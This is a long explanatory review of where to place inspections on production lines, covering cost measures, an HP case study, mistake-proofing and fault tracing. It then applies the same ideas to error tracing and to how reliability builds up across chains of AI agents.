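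Mandroli and colleagues list three ways researchers calculate unit cost: per unit started, per unit shipped and per good unit shipped. In their classification, 43 of 58 papers minimise total cost or cost per unit started, and only seven minimise cost per good unit. On a line with perfect inspectors that scraps its failures, cost per unit started and cost per good unit always favour the same plan, because the number of good units does not depend on where the inspections are. If inspectors reject some good units, the two measures can favour different plans. Minimising cost per board started would keep the inspection after stage 3, while minimising cost per good board would remove it.

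Cost per board shipped is also misleading because it counts defective boards as output. Suppose a shipped defect costs the factory $50 instead of $300, and the inspectors are perfect. Inspecting after stages 2 and 3 then gives the lowest cost per board started, $79.12. But not inspecting at all gives the lowest cost per board shipped, $89.36, even though nearly one in five of the shipped boards is defective.

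None of these measures accounts for how many boards the line can make in an hour. Penn and Raviv (2004), in *Optimizing the Quality Control Station Configuration*, therefore chose the production rate and the inspection points together to maximise profit per unit of time. Removing bad units early frees capacity at later machines, but a slow inspection station can hold up the line.

For example, suppose the oven at stage 3 can handle 100 boards an hour, every other machine has capacity to spare, and the factory can sell every good board for $150. With inspections after stages 3 and 4 only, 6.9% of the boards entering the oven are bad, and the line produces 81.3 good boards and $4,148 in profit an hour. Adding an inspection after stage 2 keeps bad boards out of the oven and raises output to 87.3 good boards an hour and profit to $4,552, a gain of about $404 an hour. Judged by cost per board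 started, the extra inspection would seem to be worth only about $90 for every 100 boards.

Now suppose the camera after stage 3 can examine only 90 boards an hour. If the factory uses it, the whole line slows down and profit falls to about $4,097, compared with $4,532 without that camera. The plan with the lowest cost per board is no longer the most profitable, because it saves 19 cents a board but loses a tenth of the output.

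Penn and Raviv also count the cost of holding unfinished work. In their example, each of four identical machines gets 95% of its units right, and the line has to start new jobs at 95% of each machine's capacity. One inspection station after the first machine cuts the average number of units in process from about 58 to 31, or by 46%. The reduction is this large because the inspection lowers the load on the last three machines from 95% to about 90%, and queues grow steeply near full capacity.

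If unfinished work costs nothing to hold, a profitable line should run at least one machine or inspection station at full capacity. *An Efficient Algorithm for Maximizing the Expected Profit* (Raviv, 2012) proves this for lines that rework their failures. As long as every station has spare capacity and each item earns a profit, the factory can earn more by making more items. This leaves a limited number of production rates to compare, and the shortest-route method finds the best inspection plan for each.

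Inspections meant mainly to trace faults to their source may need a different plan. Emadi (2026) shows in *The Critical Horizon* that evenly spaced inspections are best for this if every stage obscures the evidence of earlier faults by the same amount.

### Rules of thumb and their exceptions

A factory without the data for a full calculation can use a few rules about where inspection is likely to save money. The best known is to inspect before a costly operation. On the circuit-board line, this rule favours inspecting before the oven, but only if enough boards are bad by then. If the first two stages spoiled 4% of the boards instead of 6.9%, the inspection would cost more than it saved. The rule also fails if the defect does not show until after the operation. A component that works intermittently may look perfect before soldering and fail only when someone powers up the board.

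Another rule is to inspect before an operation that makes a defect impossible to repair. This matters only if the factory repairs defective boards, since otherwise it loses the board whenever the defect is found. Suppose a technician can reposition a chip on wet paste for $3, but the factory has to scrap the board once the solder has set. Finding the defect before the oven then saves $42 of further work and a board that has already cost $20. The loss avoided rises from $42 to about $59, and the break-even defect rate falls from 4.8% to 3.4%.

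An operation that conceals earlier work can be an even stronger reason to inspect beforehand. Raviv gives the example of a circuit board that is hard to inspect once it is inside a laptop. On the shortest-route map, the planner removes every road that passes the concealing operation without inspecting first. If fitting the case at stage 4 hid all earlier defects from the final inspector, the inspection after stage 3 would save about $27 per board instead of 19 cents. But it would not find connectors that came loose during fitting, so the factory would still need the final inspection. The reason to inspect beforehand is weaker if a final test can detect the hidden fault electrically and the case is easy to open.

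The last of these rules, to inspect before the bottleneck, works when the factory can sell everything it makes. If demand limits sales, extra oven capacity has no value, and the decision depends on cost again. Penn and Raviv point out that the rule also fails when the first machine is the bottleneck. No bad units reach that machine from an earlier one, so no inspection along the line can increase the output of good units. Inspection may still save money by preventing further work on bad units.

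Rework is a reason to inspect immediately after the bottleneck as well as before it. In Raviv's model, a unit that fails inspection goes back to the point just after the previous inspection and repeats every operation since then. With inspections after stages 2 and 4, a board with a loose connector would go back through the oven. With another inspection after stage 3, it would repeat only the fitting stage. If the oven can handle 100 boards an hour, the line can finish 87.3 good boards an hour without the extra inspection and 90 with it. The cost per good board would fall from $94.65 to $92.98, so the extra inspection is much more useful than when the factory scrapped failed boards.

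### A test at Hewlett-Packard

In *Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly*, Chevalier and Wein (1997) applied these methods at a Hewlett-Packard plant in Andover, Massachusetts. The plant made about 50 types of circuit board and put every board through three tests. An in-circuit test measured each component separately, a functional test simulated the board's working conditions, and a system test checked the finished product. Managers estimated that inspection made up about half of total manufacturing cost. They suspected that they were testing too much and had no systematic rule for when a measurement should count as a failure.

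The researchers divided defects into six types, such as missing components and bad solder joints, because each test was better at finding some types than others. For three representative types of board, they compared all eight combinations of tests. The costs included testing, repairs and defects that reached customers.

| Board type | Tests in the cheapest plan | Tests to drop | Estimated reduction in inspection costs |
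|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In-circuit and system | Functional | 20% |
| 2 | Functional | In-circuit and system | 23% |
| 3 | Functional and system | In-circuit | 6.5% |

The paper's conclusion gives the range as 10% to 20%, which does not quite match these figures. If inspection makes up half the manufacturing cost, cutting inspection cost by 20% would lower the total by about 10%.

These savings are estimates, not before-and-after measurements. The plant had always used every test, so it had no records of how later tests would perform without an earlier one. Chevalier and Wein had to assume, partly from the engineers' experience, that the number of false rejects at a test would stay the same and the number of misses would rise in proportion to the number of defects arriving. Engineers at another plant could collect better evidence by having some boards skip one test and recording what the next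 one finds.

The researchers also wanted to calculate the best limits for accepting each measurement. About 55% of the components that the in-circuit test rejected were good. To find out why, the plant measured 79 components on each of ten boards, ten times on each of three testers. For all four inductors measured, the measurement error varied more than the inductors themselves did, so the test could not separate good ones from bad. Chevalier and Wein concluded that some components needed a new test or should not be tested at all.

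Even this experiment did not give precise enough estimates to calculate the best limits, so Chevalier and Wein used a simple formula that put the limits where a component was as likely to be good as bad. They estimated that this would cut the cost of the in-circuit test by about 5% on one type of board. The engineers liked the formula because they could understand it, and used it for some key tests. The researchers think the plant would probably not have used the best limits, because they were too complicated to compute.

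The managers had been leaning towards more in-circuit testing and fewer functional tests for new boards, but the placement model led them to drop in-circuit tests for some of them. The engineers believed this saved a significant amount, although they could not separate the model's effect from other changes. The plant stopped using the model after about two years, when its products had changed and nobody on the staff could update it.

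### What most placement models leave out

Chevalier and Wein believed theirs was the first study of inspection placement to apply a model to an industrial facility. It appeared 33 years after Lindsay and Bishop's paper. Later surveys suggest that the mathematics continued to advance faster than its practical use. Rezaei-Malek and colleagues reviewed 89 papers in 2018 and reported that almost all ignored manufacturing constraints such as limits on machine capacity, investment and places for inspection stations. Most models also left out uncertainty about costs, processing times and inspectors' error rates, and few dealt with several products that had different quality requirements.

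All the inspection studies that Mandroli and colleagues reviewed also simplify by treating a unit as either good or defective, which throws away information when an instrument gives a continuous measurement. A chip slightly off its pads and one a full row away would both count as one defect. Only six of the 58 papers set the limits for accepting a unit together with the inspection location. Researchers have also done little work on measuring devices that deteriorate or break down.

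The calculation gets harder as the model becomes more realistic. Mandroli and colleagues found dynamic programming in 40% of the papers they surveyed, and Rezaei-Malek and colleagues found it in 29% of theirs. Both groups warn that it becomes impractical for large problems. The figure of 5,150 calculations for a 100-stage line assumes perfect inspectors who can see every earlier defect. At the Hewlett-Packard plant, a full calculation would have had to track the expected number of defects of each of the six types. Dividing each of those numbers into just ten levels would give a million combinations at every stage.

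Planners often use search methods that find a good plan without guaranteeing the best one. Faster computers and better software have let exact methods solve larger problems. Ronchi and colleagues generated test problems with up to 50 stations and 200 product characteristics, but the largest still took more than 100 minutes to solve. That is acceptable for planning a new line but too slow for changing the plan during a shift.

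Most models also produce a fixed plan, although machines wear. Rezaei-Malek and colleagues suggest that, when inspection is expensive, a factory should inspect less while a machine is in good condition and more as it deteriorates. Where to inspect then depends partly on when machines are maintained, since repairing a machine can make it unnecessary to inspect its output for a while. In a thesis, Gomez Aguilar (2025) plans inspection stations together with maintenance based on the machines' condition.

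## Finding the faulty stage and preventing the defect

The cheapest inspection plan for the circuit-board line removes bad boards but doesn't fix the oven that spoils one board in ten. To fix it, engineers need measurements that show which stage is failing and why. Mandroli and colleagues distinguish quality-assurance strategies, which are plans for sorting units, from diagnosis strategies, which are plans for finding causes. They found that researchers had studied the two almost independently.

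Quality assurance allows some defects and minimizes the total cost of inspection, repair, scrap and warranty claims. Diagnosis is meant to prevent almost all defects, so it usually involves finding the fewest sensors that can identify the source of a fault. It deliberately leaves out the cost of failures and treats each measurement as nearly free, because an automatic sensor costs little to run. Mandroli and colleagues argue that sorting alone becomes too expensive once customers expect almost no defects. Only three of the 58 inspection papers they classified included the cost of finding and removing a root cause.

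Diagnosis also needs different data, because an engineer has to record how far a chip is off its pads and in which direction, not just count a defect. Mandroli and colleagues note that a steady offset is fairly easy to correct by adjusting the machine. Random variation is harder, because engineers have to remove its cause or correct for it continuously.

### Preventing the defect at its source

Deming described reliance on sorting as "you burn the toast, I'll scrape", according to Curious Cat's *Deming Management Concepts*. He considered it hazardous and costly, and preferred to work on the process until its results varied less around the target. He did not think managers could achieve this by urging workers to try harder. In the tenth of his 14 points, according to Hunter's *Deming's 14 Points for Management*, he warned against slogans that demand zero defects, because most causes of low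 quality lie in the system, beyond the workers' control.

Shigeo Shingo, an industrial engineer at Toyota, focused on workers' mistakes, which he argued become defects only if nobody notices and corrects them in time. He distinguished three kinds of inspection, which Grout and Downs explain in *A Brief Tutorial*.

| Kind of inspection | Purpose | Example on the circuit-board line |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Sort finished work into good and bad | A camera after the oven diverts boards with bad joints |
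| Informative | Use the results to correct the process | The oven operator checks every board and adjusts the oven after a bad joint |
| Source | Confirm that conditions are right before work starts | The oven accepts no boards until it reaches the right temperature |

Shingo considered source inspection the ideal. Where it was not possible, he wanted workers to check every unit they made, or else every unit they received from the previous station, so that they would learn of a problem soon enough to recognise its cause.

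Checking every unit is affordable only if each check costs almost nothing. Shingo therefore relied on *poka-yoke* (mistake-proofing), simple devices that prevent a mistake or make it obvious at a glance. Grout and Downs give an example from General Motors, where a machine welded nuts to the underside of metal panels, out of the operator's sight. If the feed jammed, the machine ran without a nut, and sometimes nobody noticed until workers tried to bolt a part to the finished car body. Engineers drilled a hole through the electrode that holds the nut and put an insulated wire through it. Current now flows only if the wire touches a nut, and the machine stays idle without it. Shingo's *Zero Quality Control* describes 112 mistake-proofing devices, most of which cost less than $100.

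Some of the devices are weaker. In another of Shingo's examples, a worker who has to put a spring under each of two buttons first counts two springs into a dish. A spring left in the dish after assembly means the worker forgot one. Michel Baudin (2014) criticises the dish on his blog because it adds work, whereas better devices make the mistake impossible and add no work, so nobody has a reason to bypass them. He suggests hanging a whisker over the line, at a height where a switch would touch it only if springs were holding its buttons up.

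Mistake-proofing is better at preventing omissions than at controlling gradual drift. When defects come from variation in a measured quantity, Grout and Downs find mistake-proofing less effective than *statistical process control*, which uses regular samples to detect changes. On the circuit-board line, a pin could stop the case from closing over a loose connector, but it could not keep the solder paste at the right thickness. Shingo objected that statistical control lets some defects through between samples and maintains the defect rate instead of lowering it. Grout and Downs reply that either method reduces defects only if managers and workers act on what they learn.

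Some products will always need sorting. Curious Cat notes that Deming accepted full inspection in extreme cases, such as those involving safety. Michel Baudin's blog (2012) gives a more ordinary example, lead shot, which manufacturers make by pouring molten lead through a sieve. They roll the solid drops down chutes to find the round ones and recycle the rest. Sorting is a normal, cheap step in this process.

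### How much prevention is worth

Prevention saves money only if it costs less than the defects it prevents. With the cheapest inspection plan, which scraps every bad board, a good board from the circuit-board line costs $97.86. Suppose a change to the oven cut stage 3's failures from 10% to 5%. The inspection after stage 3 would no longer be worth its $2, and without it a good board would cost $92.93. The oven change would therefore save $4.93 per good board, compared with the $3.03 saved by adding two inspections to the one at the end of the line. It would be worth making if it cost no more than about $4.50 per board soldered.

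A second halving, to 2.5%, would save only another $2.38 per good board and be worth about $2.25 per board soldered. If each halving cost $3 a board, the factory should make only the first. Either way, it should keep the final inspection, which would still pay for itself.

This calculation treats prevention as a continuing expense, but many improvements, like the drilled electrode, are mainly a one-time cost. If a $50,000 project achieved the second halving permanently, it would pay for itself after about 21,000 good boards.

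Inspection can also make improvement possible. *Inspection, Learning and Process Quality Improvement Activity* derives a condition under which a factory should inspect and improve together, even if the inspection does not seem economical on its own. For example, the inspection after stage 3 saves only 19 cents a board by sorting, but if engineers could use its records to halve the soldering failures, those records would be worth far more. The factory could then remove the inspection.

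### Why a final test reveals little about early stages

Before improving a process, engineers have to know which stage to work on. A final test that reports only pass or fail gives them less evidence about a stage the further that stage is from the test. Emadi calculates how fast the evidence decreases with that distance.

Suppose a worn stencil raises the failure rate at stage 1 of the circuit-board line from 2% to 6%. An inspector immediately after stage 1 would see the share of good boards fall from 98% to 94%. At the end of the line, after the other stages have spoiled some boards too, the share would fall from 81.3% to 78.0%. Detecting the change there takes about 4.4 times as many boards, because the drop is smaller and random variation is larger when about a fifth of boards fail.

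Emadi measures the evidence with the *chi-squared divergence*, which is the sum of (P − Q)²/Q over all possible results. P is the probability of a result if the stage is working, and Q is its probability if the stage is faulty. The divergence is 0.028 immediately after stage 1 and 0.0064 at the end of the line. The number of units needed to detect the fault is roughly inversely proportional to the divergence.

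The *contraction rate*, η, is the largest fraction of the divergence that can survive one more stage. A rate of 1 means that a stage can preserve all the evidence. A rate of 0 means that it erases everything, because its output doesn't depend on what it receives. After k stages, at most η^k of the original divergence is left. If Δ² is the divergence immediately after the suspect stage, a test k stages later needs at least about

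1/(η^k × Δ²)

units. At a contraction rate of 0.85, this minimum doubles roughly every four stages.

Evidence of earlier faults fades when units that arrive at a stage in different conditions leave it in similar conditions. Polishing, rework and mixing lots together can all do this. In one of Emadi's examples, a polishing stage receives good, marginal and defective units. Of the good units, 85% leave as good, 14% as marginal and 1% as defective. Of the defective units, 20% leave as good, 30% as marginal and 50% as defective. Adding the smaller percentage for each grade gives an overlap of 20 + 14 + 1, or 35%, so the contraction rate is at most 0.65. A stage that repairs earlier faults improves the product but makes those faults harder to trace. A factory that grades units before and after each stage can make the same calculation from its own records.

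Rearranging the formula gives the *critical horizon*, the greatest number of stages back at which testing n units could identify a fault:

critical horizon ≈ ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η).

Emadi applies it to a chip factory with 50 stages, 10,000 test wafers and a Δ² of 0.2. A fault that raised a stage's defect rate from 2% to about 20% would produce that divergence. If the contraction rate is 0.85, the horizon is about 47 stages, so the final test cannot reliably identify a fault in the earliest stages. The factory then needs at least one intermediate inspection. If the rate is 0.90, the horizon is 72 stages, and Emadi concludes that the final test is enough.

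The second conclusion is less certain than the first. The formula gives the farthest any method could reach, and a practical method may do worse. In one of Emadi's simulations, a simple classifier was no better than chance beyond about 23 stages, although the calculated horizon was 26. The rate also has to be accurate. In the simplest case, with two grades and equal chances of moving either way, a rate of 0.85 means 3.9% of units change grade at each stage, and a rate of 0.90 means 2.6% do.

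An intermediate inspection can also make it much cheaper to find the faulty stage. If we accept a combined 10% chance of false alarms and missed faults, identifying a fault 50 stages back takes at least 13,700 wafers, which would cost $137,000 at Emadi's price of $10 per final test. With an inspection after stage 25, no fault is more than 25 stages from the next measurement, and the minimum drops to about 235 wafers. Even if each inspection costs another $50, the total is about $14,000.

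These limits apply when the final test gives only a grade. A loose connector can come only from stage 4 of the circuit-board line, so an engineer who opens a failed product can trace the fault there without statistics. The critical horizon matters more when faults from many stages look the same at the end.

### Where to measure

Each inspection gives the engineers new evidence, so the hardest fault to identify is the one at the start of the longest stretch without an inspection. If all stages have the same contraction rate, even spacing keeps that stretch as short as possible. Emadi compared ways to place three inspections on a simulated line of 20 stages. With inspections after stages 5, 10 and 15, the worst error in identifying a faulty stage was 0.41. With three uneven arrangements, it was between 0.69 and 0.77.

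If the contraction rates differ, the engineer gives each stage a length of ln(1/η), so stages that erase more evidence count as longer. The total length between inspections must not exceed ln(nΔ²), plus a small allowance for the permitted error. The engineer works from the beginning of the line and puts each inspection as late as this limit allows. Emadi proves that no other plan within the limit uses fewer inspections.

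For example, a customer might have 50 contacts with a company, the first 11 with a contraction rate of 0.6 and the rest with a rate of 0.95. With data on 1,000 customers and a Δ² of 0.3, the limit is about 5.9. The first 11 contacts use up 5.6 of that, and under the rule, the only intermediate inspection comes after the 16th contact. An inspection halfway through, after the 25th, would be too late.

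These rules are for finding which stage failed, not for sorting out bad units. They leave out the cost of defects that reach customers and of further work on bad units. A study to find a faulty stage can also end after a few hundred wafers, but sorting has to continue for as long as the process makes defects.

Some evidence of an error can disappear in a single step. *Optimal Sensor Distribution for Variation Diagnosis in Multistation Assembly Processes* (Ding, Kim and colleagues, 2003) models assembly lines where fixtures hold rigid parts in position. When parts move to the next station, a change in the fixtures can destroy some of the information about an error at the previous one. In the model, whatever information survives that first move also survives every later move, provided engineers can still measure all the relevant points on the parts. The factory should therefore measure before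 the moves that lose information, and spacing the measurements evenly has no special advantage.

### A test on AI reasoning

Emadi extends the theory to language models that reason in many steps when developers can check only the final answer. Each step corresponds to a production stage. Different partial solutions can lead to similar later ones, so the final answer may contain little evidence about an early mistake. Emadi argues that making a model's choices more random can make this evidence fade faster.

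In one experiment on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, a language model made up to 16 attempts at each problem. The attempts tended to succeed or fail together, with a correlation of about 0.49, so 16 attempts gave only as much information as about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would in theory give only as much information as about two independent attempts. Repeating a whole chain is therefore a poor substitute for checking its intermediate steps.

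In the other experiment, an automatic checker scored every step of 50 solutions. Eight solutions had wrong final answers even though at least 80% of their steps passed, and in six of those every step passed. The checker tested only whether the calculations were consistent, so checking every step could not catch a mistake in setting up the problem or extracting the answer.

Neither experiment measured how fast evidence fades in a language model. Emadi tested this fading only on simulated chains with a known contraction rate, where the results matched the formula exactly. Using the critical horizon for a real AI chain would first require measuring that chain's contraction rate.

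### Tracing errors in a chain of agents

An AI chain can provide better evidence than a finished wafer because it can keep a *trace*, a record of what each worker read, wrote and did. But a trace may be long and contain several related errors. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) helps a language model read traces by giving it a map of which types of error tend to lead to others.

The researchers build the map from traces with errors already labelled by type and position. The map links error A to error B if A usually comes first when both occur and B is more common in traces that contain A. A statistical procedure then selects a smaller set of links to test by intervention. For each link, a model rewrites the step that contains A to remove the error, then continues the run with all tool results unchanged. If B disappears often enough, the researchers treat the link as causal. In one case,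 correcting formatting errors reduced later failures to handle context.

To diagnose a trace, a model first lists the errors it can find with the help of the map. It then looks again for errors that the map links to those on the list. The map used here contains the links confirmed by intervention and the strongest correlations.

In TRAIL, one of the benchmarks, the model must identify the type of error and the step where it first appears. The next table compares two models with and without EDGE on TRAIL's traces from assistant tasks and software repair. The F1 score combines the share of reported errors that are correct with the share of actual errors found, and 100 is perfect.

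| Model and task | F1 score for error types | Correct step | Correct type and step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, assistant tasks | 33.5 → 42.1 | 35.7% → 30.2% | 13.7% → 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, software repair | 26.7 → 39.0 | 6.4% → 16.6% | 1.4% → 2.0% |
| GPT-oss-120B, assistant tasks | 25.8 → 37.2 | 16.9% → 28.0% | 4.6% → 9.5% |
| GPT-oss-120B, software repair | 22.1 → 30.1 | 2.6% → 1.6% | 0% → 0% |

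EDGE is much better at helping a model name the errors in a trace than locate them. In the main comparison, the best result for software repair was 2%, which is far too low for an engineer to rely on. EDGE can also make a model worse. It lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 score on the assistant tasks from 37.1 to 30.3.

In a second benchmark, MAST, models only have to identify whether each of 13 types of error occurred somewhere in a trace. EDGE raised GPT-4o's F1 score from 22.9 to 30.0, and most other models improved too. But a program that always answered "no" would be right 69.5% of the time, more often than any model in the main comparison. It would find no errors, so Hou and colleagues recommend considering accuracy together with the share of errors found.

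In the main comparison, the researchers built the map from all the labelled traces, including those used for testing, so they repeated the test with a fifth of the traces held out. F1 scores still rose in all four comparisons, by 1.9 to 12.4 points. Maps with randomly chosen links did worse than the real map for four of five models. The links therefore seem to contain useful information about how errors spread.

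That information helps most with errors late in a sequence. On the assistant tasks, GPT-oss-120B found 47% of planning and coordination errors, which often follow from other errors, with EDGE and 9% without it. EDGE helped it find hardly any more of the system execution errors, which tend to come first, and two other models found fewer of them with EDGE than without. An engineer looking for the original fault would want the most help with those early errors.

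The links confirmed by intervention may be more useful for this purpose, because they suggest which types of error to fix first. Hou and colleagues have not yet tested whether fixing those errors makes a chain fail less often, which would require rerunning many agent systems.

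## Estimating how errors build up in a chain of AI workers

If the workers in an AI chain fail independently, a company can forecast the chain's rolled throughput yield by multiplying their first-pass yields, as the circuit-board factory does with its stages. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) bases a planning model on this calculation and defines an agent's reliability as the probability that its output is acceptable. The paper's example uses assumed numbers, so a company would still have to measure its own workers' yields and check whether their product matches the chain's actual yield.

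### Measuring the yield of one worker

Measuring a yield requires a definition of correct output, a way to tell whether each output meets it, and enough trials. Correct output is easiest to define when there is only one right answer. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) limits its method to steps that are too small to divide sensibly, have a single correct output for each input, and produce something that can be checked objectively. Adding up an invoice meets these conditions, but writing a manual does not, because many different manuals would be acceptable and editors may disagree about which ones.

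One remedy is to have two people grade the same manuals separately and calculate *Cohen's kappa*, which is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports kappas of 0.87 to 0.91 for ratings of factual errors on four sets of tasks. That is strong agreement, but it leaves some doubt about the yield. If two editors each reject 10% of the manuals and their kappa is 0.87, they still disagree on about 2.3% of the manuals, which is nearly a quarter of the number each editor rejects.

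Jobs also vary more than circuit boards do. The oven at stage 3 solders the same joints all day, while a coding worker may get a one-line correction in the morning and a payment system in the afternoon. A yield measured on one mix of jobs does not apply to another, so the company should test each worker on jobs like those it will receive, or measure a separate yield for each type of job. It should also measure the yield again if it lowers the token limit to save money, because in Yang and Zhu's model, reliability rises with the number of tokens an agent can use for reasoning and for its answer, with diminishing returns.

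A worker can also do its own step correctly and still produce something useless, as when the coder follows a wrong specification. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measures both *step accuracy*, the share of steps that correctly update whatever came before, right or wrong, and *task accuracy*, the share of chains with no mistakes. The product rule requires each worker's yield on correct input, because a chain that is still free of errors gives the next worker correct input.

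Small samples are a bigger problem in a long chain than in a single step. If a worker makes 5 errors in 100 trials, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.2% to 11.2%. For a chain of 16 such steps, the forecast yield would range from 15% to about 70%. Even with 50 errors in 1,000 trials, it would range from 34% to 54%.

### A test of the product rule

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the rule's forecast with the results of GPT-6 Astra, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In each of the 16 steps of a chain, the model multiplied a number by one constant, added another and kept the last 16 digits. A program could calculate the right answer, and a chain counted as a failure if it contained any error. In separate calibration runs, the model got 4.9% of steps wrong. The rule therefore forecast that 44.8% of chains would succeed (0.951 to the 16th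 power), and 51 of 100 new chains did.

The forecast was close, but 100 chains are too few to test it strictly. The true success rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 61%, which fits any constant error rate per step from 3.1% to 5.4%.

The study also derives rules for how often to check a chain and for the effect of unreliable checkers. It found that error rates varied sharply with the number the model was working on. The product rule can still hold despite this variation. Suppose half the numbers never cause an error and the other half cause one 9.8% of the time. If every step draws its number at random, the chain still succeeds 44.8% of the time, because only the average error rate matters. But if half the chains contain only easy numbers and the other half only hard ones, about 60% of chains succeed. A result of 51 in 100 does not rule out either case.

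The variation matters more when the company repeats a step. A step that has just failed must have had a hard number, so its chance of failing again is 9.8%, twice the average. Zhao and colleagues found that a model that accounted for these differences predicted later failures much better than one that used a single average rate.

The product rule also assumes that an error never goes away. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a survey by Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes a simple model in which each step multiplies an existing error by some factor, so the error fades if the factor is below one and grows if it is above one. A cost estimate that starts 10% too high would be less than 1% too high after four steps that each halve the error, but 51% too high after four steps that each increase it by half. The survey offers this model as an aid to analysis, not as a measurement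 of how AI models behave. If later workers often correct earlier ones, the product of the yields is the share of chains that never went wrong, and the share with a good final result may be higher.

### Whether the risk of failure stays constant

Many AI jobs have no obvious steps to count. The research organisation METR instead measures a job's length by the time a person takes to do it, and estimates the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work fitted METR's data fairly well. The length at which an agent succeeds half the time would then be its half-life. Doubling the length of a job would square the chance of success, and an agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed at least 99% of the time only on jobs of up to 52 seconds.

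In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), however, Ord dropped the assumption that the risk of failure per minute is constant. In a new analysis, Gus Hamilton had fitted a *Weibull* curve, in which the chance of success is exp(−(t/s)^k), where t is the length of the job and s sets the scale. The risk per minute is constant if k is 1, falls during the job if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

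| Length of job compared with the 50% length | Success if risk is constant | Success if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 84% | 74% |
| Half | 71% | 63% |
| Same | 50% | 50% |
| Double | 25% | 35% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% |

The difference is much larger at high reliability. With k at 0.6, the agent with a 50% length of one hour would reach 99% only on jobs of about three seconds. Ord points out that METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% length 20 times as long. The data are not enough to choose between the curves, so a company that needs 99% reliability should not rely on any of them.

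The risk of failure may only appear to fall during a job because some jobs are harder than others. Suppose half of all jobs, whatever their length, have a half-life of 15 minutes and the other half have a half-life of four hours. The agent then succeeds on 45% of one-hour jobs and 36% of two-hour jobs. If all jobs had the same constant risk, 45% would have dropped to 20%. Each job's risk is constant here, but the risk seems to fall because the agent has already failed most of the hard jobs. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's can never rule out a risk that rises within each job.

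Running the same jobs twice can help show whether the risk of failure changes during a job. If the risk is constant within each job, succeeding twice at a one-hour job is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour job of the same difficulty. In the example above, the agent succeeds both times on 36% of the one-hour jobs, which matches its success rate on two-hour jobs. If the risk fell during a job, two successes at one-hour jobs would be less common than one success at a two-hour job, and if it rose, they would be more common.

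Ruiqi Zhao applied this test to METR's records of repeated runs and found no good evidence of a falling risk for any model. In the older of two data releases, the results suggested a rising risk for all five leading models. In the newer one, the results depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and no leading model showed a clear rise on jobs that people had been timed on.

The test assumes that repeated runs of a job fail independently and that long jobs have the same mix of difficulty as short ones. Neither assumption can be checked from the records. The apparent rise could also mean that the time a human takes is a poor measure of what makes a job hard for an AI. Ruiqi Zhao's remedy is to run the same job at several lengths, which a company could do by stopping its chain after 5, 10 and 20 steps.

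### Models that err more after their own errors

Sinha and colleagues removed the problem of mixed difficulty by making every step the same. They gave each model a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At every turn, the model received one word and added its number to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best of those tested without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. At a constant step accuracy of 99%, it would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%.

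To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of a model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the more likely the model was to be wrong at turn 100. They call this *self-conditioning*. Length alone also lowered accuracy. The largest models nearly overcame that effect when the record was free of errors, but they remained sensitive to past mistakes.

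Models trained to reason before answering did much better. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because they did not look back at those answers. In a separate test, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, which is roughly one error per 10,000 steps if the errors are independent. Removing earlier turns from the input helped models without such reasoning, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

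A newer test shows that errors can build up in one part of a job and not in another. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 400 records with its reasoning turned off. For each record, the model had to update a counter, do a short calculation and notice whether the record had appeared before. Its error rate for spotting repeats rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, but it never got the counter wrong in 8,000 steps.

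The extra errors came from repeats much more than 40 records apart, which could occur only late in the run, and from new records that the model wrongly reported as repeats. For repeats that were 5 or 40 records apart, the model missed no more in the second half than in the first, so the rise does not show that it got generally worse as the run went on. Serval also had to correct the scoring because the original program gave each line only one error label, so a wrong counter could hide a wrong sum.

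In a follow-up, Serval added 10 to the counter partway through, and the model carried the wrong value forward in all 20 runs. When an exact reminder of the true value came before every message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. The reminder came from a program that had the correct count, so a real chain would need its own reliable record. The content of the inserted text also matters, because a block of irrelevant text before each step made the counter fail in every run.

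A company with an AI chain should measure yields late in the chain as well as early, because a worker tested only on short, clean records may do worse at step 200, particularly if it can see earlier mistakes.

### How the organisation of a team changes the build-up

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from 2025 or earlier on tasks such as financial analysis, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. Teams and single agents were given the same total amount of computing. In one kind of team, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without checking them. In another, a coordinator assigned the work and reviewed the results. In the other two, agents could talk to one another, and one of these teams also had a coordinator.

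On financial analysis, the coordinator's team succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 35% for a single agent. Its members could search news and company filings in parallel. On Minecraft planning, a single agent succeeded 57% of the time, the coordinator's team 28%, and agents working separately 17%. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the item in three turns. The team gave recipe research and inventory checks to different agents, though neither task needed its own agent, and used up its budget on messages.

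The paper reports that errors were amplified 17.2 times among separate agents and 4.4 times with a coordinator. These figures estimate, from the tokens in the agents' records, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more wrong answers the agents gave. The teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. The difference between 17.2 and 4.4 is still consistent with a coordinator stopping some errors from spreading, but the failed-task ratios are the ones to use in a yield calculation.

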